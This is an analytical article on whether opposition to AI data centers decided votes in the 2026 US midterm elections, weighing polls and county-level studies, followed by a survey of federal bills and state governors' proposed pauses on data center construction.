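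A majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In an October NBC News poll, only 3% named AI data centers as the most important issue facing the country. Both results can be accurate, because a voter can call several issues major but name only one as the most important.

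Neither question can show that anyone changed their vote. A lifelong Democrat who strongly opposes data centers would call them a major factor and still vote Democratic.

Reason also mentions contrary evidence from an analysis of advertising, in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centers, which left Democrats less to gain from the issue. Another explanation is that campaigns buy most of their ads in close races, where candidates do worse than in safe ones whatever their ads are about. Comparing each candidate's result with the forecast for that seat would partly correct for this.

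The most detailed estimate comes from Humans First, a conservative group concerned with AI safety, which compared results in 1,540 counties across 16 states. Counties with large data centers moved 2.2 percentage points further toward Democrats than other counties in the same state, according to Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026), and the gap appeared in 14 of the 16 states. Among counties that President Trump had won by at least 20 points, those with only proposed data centers moved 1.1 points further toward Democrats, after the group adjusted for population, race, past voting and whether the county was rural.

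The adjusted figure is more convincing than the first one because data centers cluster near cities, power lines and growing suburbs, and such places might have moved toward Democrats for other reasons. The group says it has found an association but has not proved a cause. It also campaigns on AI, so an independent check of its data would be valuable.

In its turnout figures, the number of Republican votes fell by 1.1% more in strongly Republican counties with large data centers than in similar counties without them. The number of Democratic votes showed no significant difference. That suggests some Republicans stayed home or skipped the race rather than switching parties. The effect would be small, though. In a county that splits 70% to 30%, losing 1.1% of the Republican votes reduces the Republican lead by only about half a percentage point.

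Even if data centers caused the whole 2.2-point gap, they would have decided few elections. If counties with data centers cast half of a state's votes, the statewide effect would be about 1.1 points, enough to change only a very close race. By comparison, rural counties nationwide moved more than 15 points toward Democrats between 2024 and 2026, according to a Washington Post story quoted in Political Wire's *Rural Voters in GOP Strongholds Helped Carry Democrats* (2026).

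Most of those rural counties have no data center. The Daily Yonder, which covers rural America, found that only about 6% of the operating data centers it mapped in June 2026 were in rural counties. Living near a data center can't explain a swing that large, though proposed projects and national news could have influenced voters in counties without one.

The comparison between counties can also understate the effect of data centers on the vote. If ads about data centers changed votes equally in every county of a state, counties with and without data centers would shift by the same amount, and the study would find no effect. It can detect only the additional effect of having a data center nearby. A better study would follow the same voters from before the campaign to after it and record which ads they saw.

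Heatmap News' *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) concludes that data centers probably didn't flip many votes, although the night was "horrible" for the industry. That seems right. Newsweek draws a stronger conclusion because it rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost as AI "boosters". But it doesn't say how many of the Republicans who won were also boosters, so the 13 defeats are weak evidence for its conclusion.

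### What Congress may do

Before the election, federal lawmakers had agreed on little except protecting electricity customers, as the Ratepayer Protection Act would do, though other proposals went much further.

Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican quoted in the Journal's report, worked with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal on several bills. Their GRID Act would require large data centers to get electricity from sources separate from the grid that serves households. This would keep them from competing with households for power, but could lead to more private gas plants like xAI's in Southaven. Their GUARD Act, on children and AI companions, would not affect data center construction.

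Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centers that would last until Congress passed safeguards on matters such as jobs, safety and energy costs. The moratorium has no fixed end date, so it could become close to a ban if a divided Congress failed to pass those safeguards. In November senior House Democrats also called for a national halt. Their call has no legal force, but Democrats will control the House from January 2027 and can then decide which bills get a vote there.

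Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. A moratorium would then need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which means winning over some Republicans. President Trump could veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. A national moratorium is therefore very unlikely before 2029. A law that makes data centers pay for grid upgrades has a much better chance, since almost every member of the House has already voted for one.

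Governors can act sooner. Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers will replace Republican governors in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Governors-elect Keisha Lance Bottoms of Georgia and Hannah Pingree of Maine have called for statewide pauses.

Texas matters most to the industry. The data firm Cleanview estimated that Hinojosa's proposed pause could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned capacity, Heatmap News reported. Developers probably would never have built much of that capacity anyway. The pause's effect will depend on whether it covers projects that already have permits, and on how long the legislature takes to replace it with permanent rules. Shares in AI and data center companies fell after the election.
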